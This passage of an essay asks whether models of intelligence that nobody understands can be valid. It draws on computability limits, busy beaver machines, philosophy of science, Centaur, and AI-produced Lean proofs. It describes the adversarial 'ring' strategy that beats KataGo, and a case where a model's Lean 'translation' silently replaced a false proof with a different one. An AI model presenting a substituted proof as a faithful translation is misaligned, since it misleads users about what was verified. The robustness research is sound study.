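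A complex predictor can still be easy to understand. For any n, Legg describes a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and whose own complexity is only slightly more than n. It stores a number, h, which is how many programs of up to n bits go on producing digits for ever. To guess the next digit, it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have produced one more digit than the sequence has so far. It ignores those that don't match the sequence, and copies the next digit from the first one that does. Once the sequence is long enough, only the h endless programs get that far, and one of them generates the true sequence.

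That description takes a paragraph, and nearly all the predictor's complexity is in h. For n = 1,000, h has at most 302 decimal digits. The complete predictor might fit on a page or two, and a reader could understand why it works. But nobody could use it without the right value of h, and there is no general method for finding it.

Nor could anyone prove that a proposed value was right. A program could search through all possible proofs in some formal system, such as set theory, until it found a proof that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and then print that predictor. The program would be short, because apart from a fixed part it needs only the number n, which takes about 20 bits to write even when n is a million. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of the predictor, but by Theorem 4.3 no description much shorter than n exists.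 So beyond some value of n the search must fail. This is Legg's Theorem 7.1, which states that powerful predictors exist, but that past a certain point no formal system can prove that any particular predictor is this powerful.

Legg puts the threshold "in the order of 1000" bits, or about 125 characters of text, for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, but he doesn't show a calculation. He concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Developers found today's methods largely by experiment, but for more ordinary reasons, and their success is not evidence that they have reached this limit.

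### How much of this applies to the real world?

Legg proves in Lemma 6.2 that the sequences that defeat powerful predictors are very slow to compute. One short predictor learns every sequence whose nth digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps the programs that have produced those n digits and at least one more, then takes its prediction from the first of them in a fixed order. Wrong programs eventually fail to match the data, and the predictor drops them.

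After only 50 digits, the predictor needs about 5 × 10³⁰ steps to make its next guess. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 160,000 years.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 4.3. A program can still construct a sequence that defeats the short predictor, but it must run the predictor at every step, which takes it over the limit of 2ⁿ steps. By the thousandth digit that limit is about 10³⁰¹ steps, more than any physical process we know of could use. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short and very general predictor for realistic environments. We still don't know whether such a predictor could also be fast, which is why Salamon and colleagues asked about *efficient* algorithms.

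Part of Legg's argument still matters when computing time is limited. He notes that it also works for complexity measures that include computing time, since reversing a guess takes almost no computation. A predictor that takes one second per guess will lose to an opponent who wants to be unpredictable and has a copy of it and a slightly faster computer. So no practical model of intelligence can guarantee success against every opponent.

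The theorem also concerns only what a predictor must contain before it sees any data. Legg describes the extra complexity as special information that nobody could learn just by observing the sequence. A trained network's millions of weights come from data, so they are not an example of this extra complexity. The theorem is compatible with Sutton's view that short general methods can discover very complicated contents.

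### Can anyone prove that a model is minimal?

Gregory Chaitin, one of the mathematicians who developed the theory of program size, argues in *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002) that comprehension is compression. In his view, a scientific theory is like a program for calculating observations, and the smaller the program, the better the theory. He calls a program "elegant" if no smaller program in the same language produces the same output. If comprehension is compression, the smallest model of intelligence should be the one people understand best.

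However, an elegant program cannot be compressed much. If a much smaller program could print it, a computer could run that program and then run the result, which would be a shorter way to get the same output. So no one can understand a large elegant program by finding a much shorter description of it.

Chaitin also proves that people can't, in general, establish that a program is elegant. His proof resembles the one Legg later used. Suppose a routine searches the theorems of some mathematical theory for a proof that a program P is elegant, where P is larger than the routine and the theory's own program combined. If the routine finds such a proof, it runs P and prints P's output. The routine and the theory would then together be a smaller program with the same output as P, so P could not be elegant. Every output has an elegant program, so there are infinitely many elegant programs, but any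 one theory can prove the elegance of only finitely many.

The astrophysicist John Barrow applied this to physics, arguing that even if physicists had the simplest possible theory of everything, they could never be sure it was the simplest. The same uncertainty would affect a large model of intelligence, but not necessarily a small one. Chaitin mentions that the physicist Stephen Wolfram fits essentially all the axioms of traditional mathematics on two pages, and adds that a program to generate all the theorems would be larger. Chaitin's proof therefore doesn't rule out results about a sorting routine of 17 instructions, such as the one AlphaDev found.

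Elegance is also a stricter standard than the one Fung's sorting program failed. To prove that a program is elegant, someone has to rule out every smaller program, including those that use a completely different idea, and removing parts one at a time can't do that. Researchers could therefore learn that every part of a model of intelligence is necessary without proving that no smaller model exists.

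Chaitin deliberately ignores how long programs take to run. He accepts that the consequences of simple laws can be slow and difficult to deduce, but thinks the size of a theory matters more. To fully understand a model, though, people must be able to predict what it will do, and this can be difficult even for a very small program.

### Small programs that resist analysis

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. For each combination of state and symbol, a table lists what to write, which way to move and which state comes next, so a machine with five states and two symbols needs only ten entries. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how long an n-state machine that starts on a blank tape can run and still halt. The answer, S(n), is called the busy beaver number. It is 1, 6, 21 and 107 for one to four states.

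*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870. The large online collaboration behind it had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Algorithms settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13, Skelet #1, runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters an endless loop. Another, Skelet #17, fitted none of the categories that researchers had devised. Xu (2024) proved in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* that this machine never halts, and the computer-checkable version of the proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

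Forecasts about this problem have often been too pessimistic. In 1963 Radó described the prospects for S(4) as "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof of its value 20 years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5), but a contributor to the collaboration released a proof in 2024.

S(6) remains unsolved. The longest-running six-state machine proved to halt dates from June 2025, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that the numbers involved are too large to physically write out in standard notation. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,094 six-state machines that were still unclassified in August 2026.

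One of these machines, Antihydra, is a good example of how a person can understand a program in most respects and still be unable to answer a basic question about it. Researchers have proved that its 12 table entries amount to repeatedly changing two numbers, a and b, which start at 0 and 4:

- If b is even, add 2 to a and change b to 3b/2 + 2.
- If b is odd and a is above 0, subtract 1 from a and change b to 3(b + 1)/2.
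- If b is odd and a is 0, halt.

The pairs run (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36), (7, 56) and so on. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, odd values of b outnumber even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even values are about equally common, a keeps growing and the machine should run forever, but nobody has proved that it does.

Busy beaver researchers call such machines Cryptids. Many of them resemble the Collatz problem, an unsolved puzzle about a rule that halves even numbers but triples odd ones and adds 1. In 1972 John Conway proved that no algorithm can answer every question about where rules of this general kind lead, but his proof doesn't show that the question about Antihydra is unanswerable.

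AI systems have begun to analyse these machines too. Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a system on the company's Gemini language model. It runs a machine, looks for repeating patterns on the tape, proposes compact rules and tries to prove them. The proof checker Lean verifies the proofs. The system found exact rules for 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis. Nobody yet knows whether any of the 11 halts. The researchers provisionally call them Cryptids, although the busy beaver community reserves that name for machines whose underlying problem it considers hard.

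With more states, the questions become as hard as any in mathematics. One 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. Another, with 748 states, halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict one another. Gödel showed that such axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so, as Blanchard and colleagues explain, S(748) cannot be determined within set theory. Researchers have since built versions with 636 and 432 states, which have not yet been verified. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that even S(20) cannot be determined within set theory.

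Most small programs are not this hard to understand. Algorithms determined whether nearly all the five-state machines halt, and the well-known exceptions are famous for their difficulty. Unlike these machines, a model of intelligence would also have a purpose, which would help people reason about how its parts work together. The busy beaver results establish only that a short program isn't necessarily understandable. They also make it likely that people could know the exact principles of an intelligent system and still be unable to prove that it will never do some particular thing.

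### Charlesworth's theorem about comprehending oneself

Another result, which Yampolskiy cites in his case for incomprehensible AI, appears to set a limit on understanding. In *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, Charlesworth (2014) considers an agent A, which may be a person, a computer or a group of both, and a program S meant to determine whether other programs halt. He proves that if A can correctly deduce certain facts about when S is right or wrong, then A can also correctly deduce that S lacks some of A's ability to solve halting problems.

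The proof uses a program called CheckMate, which queries S about whether CheckMate itself will halt. CheckMate then loops forever if S answers that it halts, and halts if S answers that it doesn't. Either answer is therefore wrong, and if A can prove which one S gives, A can infer that the opposite is true. If S never answers, CheckMate waits forever, so the correct answer is that it doesn't halt, which A can prove but S has failed to give. Charlesworth warns that this informal version could lead to paradoxes like "this sentence is false", and his theorem requires A to give formal proofs in arithmetic.

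Now suppose S is an accurate simulation of A. S then has all of A's ability, so A can't correctly deduce that S lacks some of it. A therefore can't have made the deductions about S that the theorem starts from. Charlesworth says the theorem appears to restrict only an agent's comprehension of itself. But the same argument applies to any other program that correctly settles every halting problem A can settle, which might one day include an AI system.

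Unlike Gödel's theorem, this result allows for agents that make mistakes. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, explains that Gödel's argument works only for a consistent reasoner, because in ordinary logic, anything can be proved from a single contradiction. People often contradict themselves. In Charlesworth's theorem, A can be wrong about everything except S.

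Charlesworth turns this into a claim about understanding by relying on the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that people don't really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. Marr believed something similar about vision. Charlesworth's version, Knuth's Thesis, says that to fully understand a phenomenon, a person must be able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. He took no position on the thesis in 2014, but in 2019 he adopted it as his criterion for understanding and concluded that either human thought is not computation, or people have a blind spot about understanding their own thought, or both.

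Charlesworth's theorem requires deductions far beyond what Knuth's remark suggests. For every possible program, A must be able to prove whether S's verdict on it is wrong. An S of about three lines could run a program for a million steps, then print "halts" if it has stopped and "does not halt" if it hasn't. A first-year student can understand this S completely in the ordinary sense, and can explain why it will sometimes be wrong. Yet it prints "does not halt" for the 25-state Goldbach machine, and the student would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to prove whether that is wrong. The conjecture is still unsolved, so no living mathematician understands this S by Charlesworth's standard.

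Charlesworth says that the requirement on A could be greatly reduced, and the proof depends mainly on what A can deduce about CheckMate. But a weaker requirement also leads to a less worrying conclusion, that people cannot prove certain things about how an accurate simulation of themselves handles one specially constructed question. This hardly affects ordinary scientific understanding. Physiologists understand how the heart pumps blood without being able to answer every question about a simulated heart, and researchers could understand the principles of intelligence in the same way.

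### Which of these limits bind AI systems?

All of these limits apply to AI systems, and some apply more certainly to them than to people. No AI system on an ordinary computer can calculate Solomonoff's sums exactly or is exempt from Legg's bound on predictors, because both results apply to every program. They apply to human thought only if it too is a kind of computation. Charlesworth designed his theorem to cover all agents, whether or not they are computers.

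The limits on proof apply to anyone who reasons within a fixed formal theory. An AI system might adopt stronger axioms than mathematicians use now, and could then prove that somewhat larger programs are minimal or that somewhat more powerful predictors work. But the new theory would have its own threshold, and nobody could prove the new axioms from the old theory. Chaitin points out that human fields of thought change too, so people could adopt the same axioms. If an AI system ever recognised the model by which it works, it might be no better able than its developers to prove that no simpler model would do.

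An AI system's greater speed and memory would help in practice, but none of these theorems describes a model that an AI system could understand and a person with enough time, paper and computing power could not.

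## Can a model that nobody understands be valid?

A model that nobody understands can still predict correctly and can be enough to build a working system, as today's trained networks show. It is much less clear that such a model could be valid in the sense of explaining why the system works. Philosophers disagree about how much science loses without that explanation, and about how anyone could tell whether an opaque model predicts or works as well as it seems to.

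### Theories that scientists can think with

The philosopher Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that scientists understand a phenomenon only when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. He counts a theory as intelligible if they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. The kinetic theory, which treats a gas as many tiny moving particles, passes this test easily. Heating a gas in a sealed container makes the particles move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. AIXI fails the test because knowing its formula gives little idea of what it will do.

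In 2005 de Regt and Dennis Dieks imagined an oracle whose predictions always came true. They denied that it would be a scientific theory, because scientists also want to understand how predictions arise and to get a feel for what a theory implies in new situations. De Regt adds that a theory rarely fits a real situation as it stands, so scientists must decide what to simplify and which effects to ignore, and they can't do this well if they can't reason with the theory.

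The practical reason for wanting a model that people understand weakens as science depends less on human scientists. If machines also make the simplifications, the theory has to suit the machines, and people may not need to understand it. The remaining argument is that an oracle lacks something science is meant to provide, but someone who mainly wants cures or forecasts might not miss it.

### Is a good record enough?

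Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity Zednik uses, wrote in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009) that computers are displacing people from the centre of the search for knowledge. Nobody can check every step of a large climate simulation, but climate science could hardly do without one. Humphreys accepted that science has to work this way, and asked how people should evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

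Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that a person can be justified in believing a simulation's result if a reliable process produced it, even if the person can't follow the process. The idea comes from reliabilism, an older theory of knowledge. For example, people knew that there was a tree in front of them long before anyone understood the retina, because eyesight is usually accurate about such things.

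Durán and Formanek name four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is that its code solves the equations correctly and its results match measurements. The second is that a result holds when the model's assumptions change. The third is that the method has a good record on earlier problems, and the fourth is that experts think the output makes sense.

Much of this evidence, though, depends on somebody understanding something about the model. People chose the equations in a climate simulation, so they know what the code should do. The part they can't follow is mainly the long chain of arithmetic. Nobody chose the procedure that a trained network follows, so there is nothing to check its workings against, and its users have to rely much more on its track record.

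The physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, is content with a model that nobody understands. His example is the search for top quarks, unstable particles that physicists identify from the debris of their decay. The traditional method looks for signs that theory predicts, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. A neural network trained on simulated collisions does significantly better. Physicists can extract a few simple measurements that account for part of the network's success, but the network always outperforms them. Schwartz expects this gap to grow, and thinks machines may use concepts more powerful than symmetry that people will never grasp. We don't expect to teach calculus to a cat, he argues, so we shouldn't expect machines to be able to explain everything to us.

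The top quark example supports a more modest conclusion, because people understand nearly everything around the opaque network. Physicists build the collision simulations on the Standard Model, their extremely well tested theory of particles, and they know the right answer for every simulated collision. Schwartz's forecast about concepts beyond human reach relies heavily on comparing language models' parameters to animals' synapses, which is poor evidence about who can form which concepts.

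### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that people can use an opaque model to understand a phenomenon, provided they know in general terms what the model does. The obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the patterns in the model with whatever produces the phenomenon.

She compares image classifiers that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already had good evidence that cancerous moles look different from harmless ones, so the network's success can add to their understanding of diagnosis. Another classifier supposedly identified people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its developers connected its success with hormones before birth but had no comparable evidence for this, and the network may have picked up on grooming or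 on how people choose to photograph themselves.

I find no better account among these for telling useful opaque models from useless ones.

Her account poses a problem for models of intelligence, however, because the evidence for a link comes from outside the model. It usually comes from people who already have part of a theory, as doctors did for moles. Nobody has an agreed theory of intelligence, so an opaque model of it would begin with a great deal of link uncertainty.

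### Centaur

Psychologists usually write a separate model for each kind of experiment. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) tried to cover them all with one. They took Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and trained it further on Psych-101, their dataset of more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They wrote out each experiment as text, including what participants saw and did, and the model learned to predict each participant's next response.

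Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did in almost every comparison. The researchers then tested it on less familiar tasks. They replaced the spaceship in one experiment's story with a magic carpet, used a gambling task with three options when the similar tasks in Psych-101 had only two, and tested logical reasoning, which Psych-101 did not include. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama did on all of these tasks.

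Centaur is therefore valid as a predictor over an unusually wide range. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour and not cognition, because it doesn't propose a mechanism by which people think. On this view, more accurate predictions would not bring Centaur closer to a theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could give the same answers. Centaur's supporters therefore need functionalism, roughly the view that a mental process is defined by what it does and not by what carries it out. The paper criticises them for assuming this without defending it.

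Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A Model without a Theory*, make a criticism that experiments can settle. People can usually repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur repeated as many as 256. The researchers also got it to produce reaction times of a millisecond, far faster than any person. Limits on memory and speed shape how people choose, and Centaur can evidently predict many of their choices without having those limits.

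Binz and colleagues gave a partial answer in their own paper, where they called Centaur a first step and left the theory for later. They also showed how that step might help. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability. A second AI model suggested that people count the favourable ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted and this rule missed, and found that people sometimes followed the best expert even against the count. A revised rule that blended the two strategies predicted choices about as well as Centaur, and anyone can understand it. Centaur is still not a theory of cognition, but this example shows that an opaque model can reveal how much an understandable one still has to explain.

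### Superhuman programs with a simple weakness

An opaque system can also appear to work almost perfectly until someone tries a kind of case it handles badly. The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang and colleagues, describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

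The winning strategy is simple. The attacker lets KataGo build a group of stones that closes into a ring, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save the group. The attack worked even when KataGo's search made ten million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

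KataGo's record had seemed about as good as possible, but it came from games against opponents who were trying to play well, and good players have little reason to play like this. A reliabilist could fairly say that KataGo was reliable in those conditions and that nobody should have claimed more. We have to claim more for a model of intelligence, because it is meant to cover open-ended domains. Legg's argument already implied that every predictor has some opponent that can defeat it, but it was surprising that KataGo's could be so simple.

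People now understood how to beat KataGo, but they didn't know what calculation produced the weakness, and understanding the attack didn't tell them how to repair the program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on positions that people had constructed by hand, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

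### Proofs that computers accept before people digest them

Mathematics can offer a much stronger guarantee than a record of wins. If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether or not anyone has read the proof. A machine-checked proof that nobody understands is therefore a good test case for whether correctness is enough.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an internal model used, on average, about as much computing per result as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 problems with Lean proofs at release. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with Lean proofs at 42%.

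The checking made a difference. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) points out that the withdrawn papers belonged to a group of papers without Lean proofs.

However, Lean can't check that its version of a problem is the one mathematicians meant. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release as a whole. This should be easy to check in some cases. The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but the Lean statement of the theorem is nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake in the translation.

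Nor does Lean show that the argument people read is the one it accepted. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a false proof of this, which factorises the expression as

(x − 1)(x + 1)²

At x = 0 the original expression is 1, but this product is −1. When they asked Astra to write the argument in Lean, it wrote a different argument with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the false proof was sound.

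They found the same kind of mismatch in the proof that OpenAI had announced in September for the Navier–Stokes problem. That proof is meant to show that solutions to the equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. Another bound differs between the paper and the Lean version in both statement and proof.

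Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen told reporters that the Lean code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). So mathematicians may have very good evidence that the theorem is true, but the only explanation written for them remains unchecked.

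### What mathematicians say is missing

Some of the papers are hard to read because they are badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out.

Others have a complaint that better writing would only partly address. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They describe solving problems as a proxy for conceptual understanding. When people solved a famous problem, they usually had to invent a new method. Others then discussed and simplified the method until it could appear in a textbook. An AI system can produce the solution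 without starting that process. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) goes further and calls human understanding the real product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs its "residue".

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks these objections won't hold up over time. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding change. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic forms of symmetry, took decades and thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects mathematicians to work together to interpret AI proofs in a similar way.

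The comparison is fair as a forecast, but it doesn't yet describe the October papers. Different people wrote the parts of the classification, so somebody had worked through each part, whereas a proof can go straight from a model to Lean without anyone working through it. There are signs that people can catch up. Leech and colleagues have already summarised the main idea of the zeta-function paper, which makes two existing methods of comparison work together, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding such results.

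Some proofs may never reach that stage. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman imagines that the Riemann hypothesis is true but that its shortest proof is 10 billion lines long. Reading it at one line per second, without stopping, would take about 317 years. If Lean accepted the proof, mathematicians could build on the theorem with confidence, but they still would not have learned, in any useful sense, why it is true.

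### Would anyone use such a discovery?

In the 2026 essay *The Legibility Problem*, computational biologist Matthew Carter worries that correct scientific discoveries could go unused. He expects AI systems to develop concepts that don't correspond to ours and to express them in forms that suit other AI systems. A discovery helps people only after someone turns it into a drug, a material or a policy, and laboratories, clinics and regulators need to understand it along the way. Carter thinks the main danger is that discoveries will get lost in more output than any institution can sort through.

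Carter admits that people already use things they don't understand. Chess players study computer moves that even grandmasters can't fully explain. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over about 70 years, and scientists still don't fully know how it works. But he says that metformin came out of a long chain of human experiments, and that AI discoveries might not.

Metformin nonetheless counts against his stronger claim that people cannot deploy a discovery they cannot interpret. A clinical trial can show that a drug works without showing why, and doctors could test a drug invented by an AI system in the same way. Anyone can likewise play a chess move without understanding it. Carter's argument is stronger for discoveries that make sense only inside an unfamiliar theory, because people wouldn't know what to test. If an opaque model of intelligence came as a program, people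 could run it without being able to interpret it, but if it came as a set of principles in alien concepts, it might well go unread.

Carter doesn't want research to slow down. He proposes new places to store AI findings, and systems that explain discoveries rather than make them. Together they would act as a "translation layer" between human and AI science. He leaves open how much people would need to understand before they could act.

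### Where validity requires understanding

If a valid model is one that explains why a system works, then validity requires understanding. The weights of the list-sorting network contained what was needed to explain how it sorts, but someone still had to extract McDougall's rule from them to have an explanation. Someone might object that an explanation consists of facts, which hold whether or not anyone grasps them, but by that standard the weights alone would already have been an explanation.

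Whoever understands the model might not have to be human. If Schwartz is right, a model could be a valid explanation of intelligence for machines alone. People could use its answers but would not understand how it reached them.

Prediction and construction don't require understanding in the same way, but people need some reason to expect that a model will keep working. Lean can provide that reason for a theorem because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove. Nobody can state as exactly what it means to solve problems across open-ended domains, and KataGo shows that a superb record can reveal little about untried cases. An opaque model of intelligence might be enough to build a mind, and be valid in that sense, even if people had no good way to find out how far its abilities extended.

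## Have machines found ways of learning that people do not understand?

Nobody has yet found an opaque model of intelligence, but automated searches have found circuits, calculations and learning rules that no person designed. People understand some of these completely and others only in outline. How well they understand a result depends largely on what the search works with, such as silicon, the weights of a network or lines of code.

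### A circuit that used more than its wiring

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to design a circuit on a real chip. The circuit's task, described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996), was to tell a 1 kHz electrical tone from a 10 kHz one by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Many people thought this couldn't be done under the experiment's constraints. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, but this circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. It had only 100 logic cells, which respond within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves they had to time.

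Software could reconfigure the chip's cells, and a string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and which neighbours it took input from. Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two frequencies. Higher-scoring strings had more offspring, which combined their parents' bits with a few random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors. The experiment took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

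Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. Only about half of the cells had any chain of connections to the output. A program fixed cells at a constant value, one after another, and undid the change whenever performance suffered. This left 32 cells unfixed, some of which had no connection through which they could affect the output. Fixing one of these badly disrupted the circuit, even though its output was connected to nothing. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

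This circuit is close to minimal, judged by whether it still works when parts are removed. Thompson does not explain in his paper how the 32 cells time a tone, so it is possible to identify all of a circuit's necessary parts and still be far from explaining how it works.

The circuit worked under some conditions that the search had not included. It gave a steady 5 volts for every tested frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz. It also worked perfectly across the temperature range, about 10°C wide, that the chip had been exposed to during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output was wrong a small part of the time.

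Thompson expected the circuit to fail on another chip of the same type, because no two chips are physically identical. In a milder test in 1996, he moved the final population of circuits to a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The 1,800 bits therefore did not fully describe the circuit, which also depended on the physical properties of the patch of silicon where it evolved.

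Thompson also explains why engineers don't produce circuits like this. They divide a system into parts that they can understand separately, and restrict how the parts interact, because they could not otherwise predict what a design will do. An evolutionary search only needs to measure the result, so it can use interactions that an engineer would rule out.

### Addition as rotation

Networks also learn methods that few people would choose. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that had learned modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 = 3. Most people would add the numbers and subtract 12, but the networks turned each number into an angle and added the angles.

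*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) calls this the "trigonometric" algorithm. For numbers a and b, it uses these identities:

```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) - sin(wa) × sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)
```

Here w is the angle for one step round the circle. On a clock with 12 hours it can be 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. The cosine and sine of 240° are −0.5 and −0.866, and those of 210° are −0.866 and −0.5. The identities then give:

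```
cos = (-0.5) × (-0.866) - (-0.866) × (-0.5) = 0.433 - 0.433 = 0
sin = (-0.866) × (-0.866) + (-0.5) × (-0.5) = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1
```

The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, which is three o'clock. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. In this sum, the candidate 3 gets a score of 1, while 2 and 4 each get 0.866 and 9 gets −1.

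The standard version of the task has 113 numbers, so neighbouring answers are hard to tell apart. If each step is 1/113 of a circle, the numbers on either side of the right answer score 0.998. The networks used several step sizes at once and added the scores, which helps because a wrong answer that nearly ties on one step size usually does worse on another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that these networks use three to eight step sizes.

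Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining the weights and by removing particular frequencies to see what stopped working. Their explanation also explained grokking, in which such a network first memorises its examples and seems to learn nothing general, then suddenly starts to answer new sums correctly. By measuring the trigonometric parts directly, they found that these had been growing gradually before the jump, although the network's test results did not show it.

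The algorithm was easier to understand because mathematicians have known these identities for centuries and every sum has an agreed answer. The researchers had to recognise old mathematics in an unexpected place, but did not need a new concept. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the algorithm as "completely understandable", but notes that its use of Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, is specific to modular addition.

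*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that a network that produces its answers as images also uses the same identities. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites evidence that different training settings lead to different circuits even for this one task, so an explanation of one network that adds may not apply to another.

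### A learning rule made of weights

Thompson's circuit and the addition networks each perform one task. A model of intelligence would need to cover learning itself, and the nearest case comes from reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions and receives rewards, and an update rule uses the results to change the agent's weights. Researchers normally write these rules as equations. In DQN, a well-known rule from DeepMind, the agent predicts how much reward will follow an action. The rule moves that prediction towards the reward the agent received plus the reward it predicts from the next situation onward.

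A Google DeepMind team (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) reported in *Nature* that it had replaced the equations with a neural network, which it calls the meta-network. The resulting rules are known as DiscoRL.

1. The agent produces probabilities for its possible actions, along with some conventional predictions, such as the value of each action. It also produces lists of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
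2. The meta-network reads a short stretch of the agent's experience, including its outputs and rewards. It then produces targets for the action probabilities and for the numbers without a meaning.
3. Training changes the agent's weights so that its outputs move closer to those targets.
4. A slower process changes the meta-network itself, so that agents trained with it earn more reward.

The last step uses calculus. Let m stand for the meta-network's weights, θ for the agent's weights and J for the reward the agent earns. The chain rule then gives

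```
dJ/dm = dJ/dθ × dθ/dm
```

The first factor measures how a change in the agent would affect its reward, and the second measures how a small change to the rule would change the agent that comes out of training. Oh and colleagues averaged the product of the two over a large population of agents in different games and adjusted m accordingly. The meta-network began with random weights, so the rule was random at first. The extra numbers came to have a use only because some ways of using them led to better agents.

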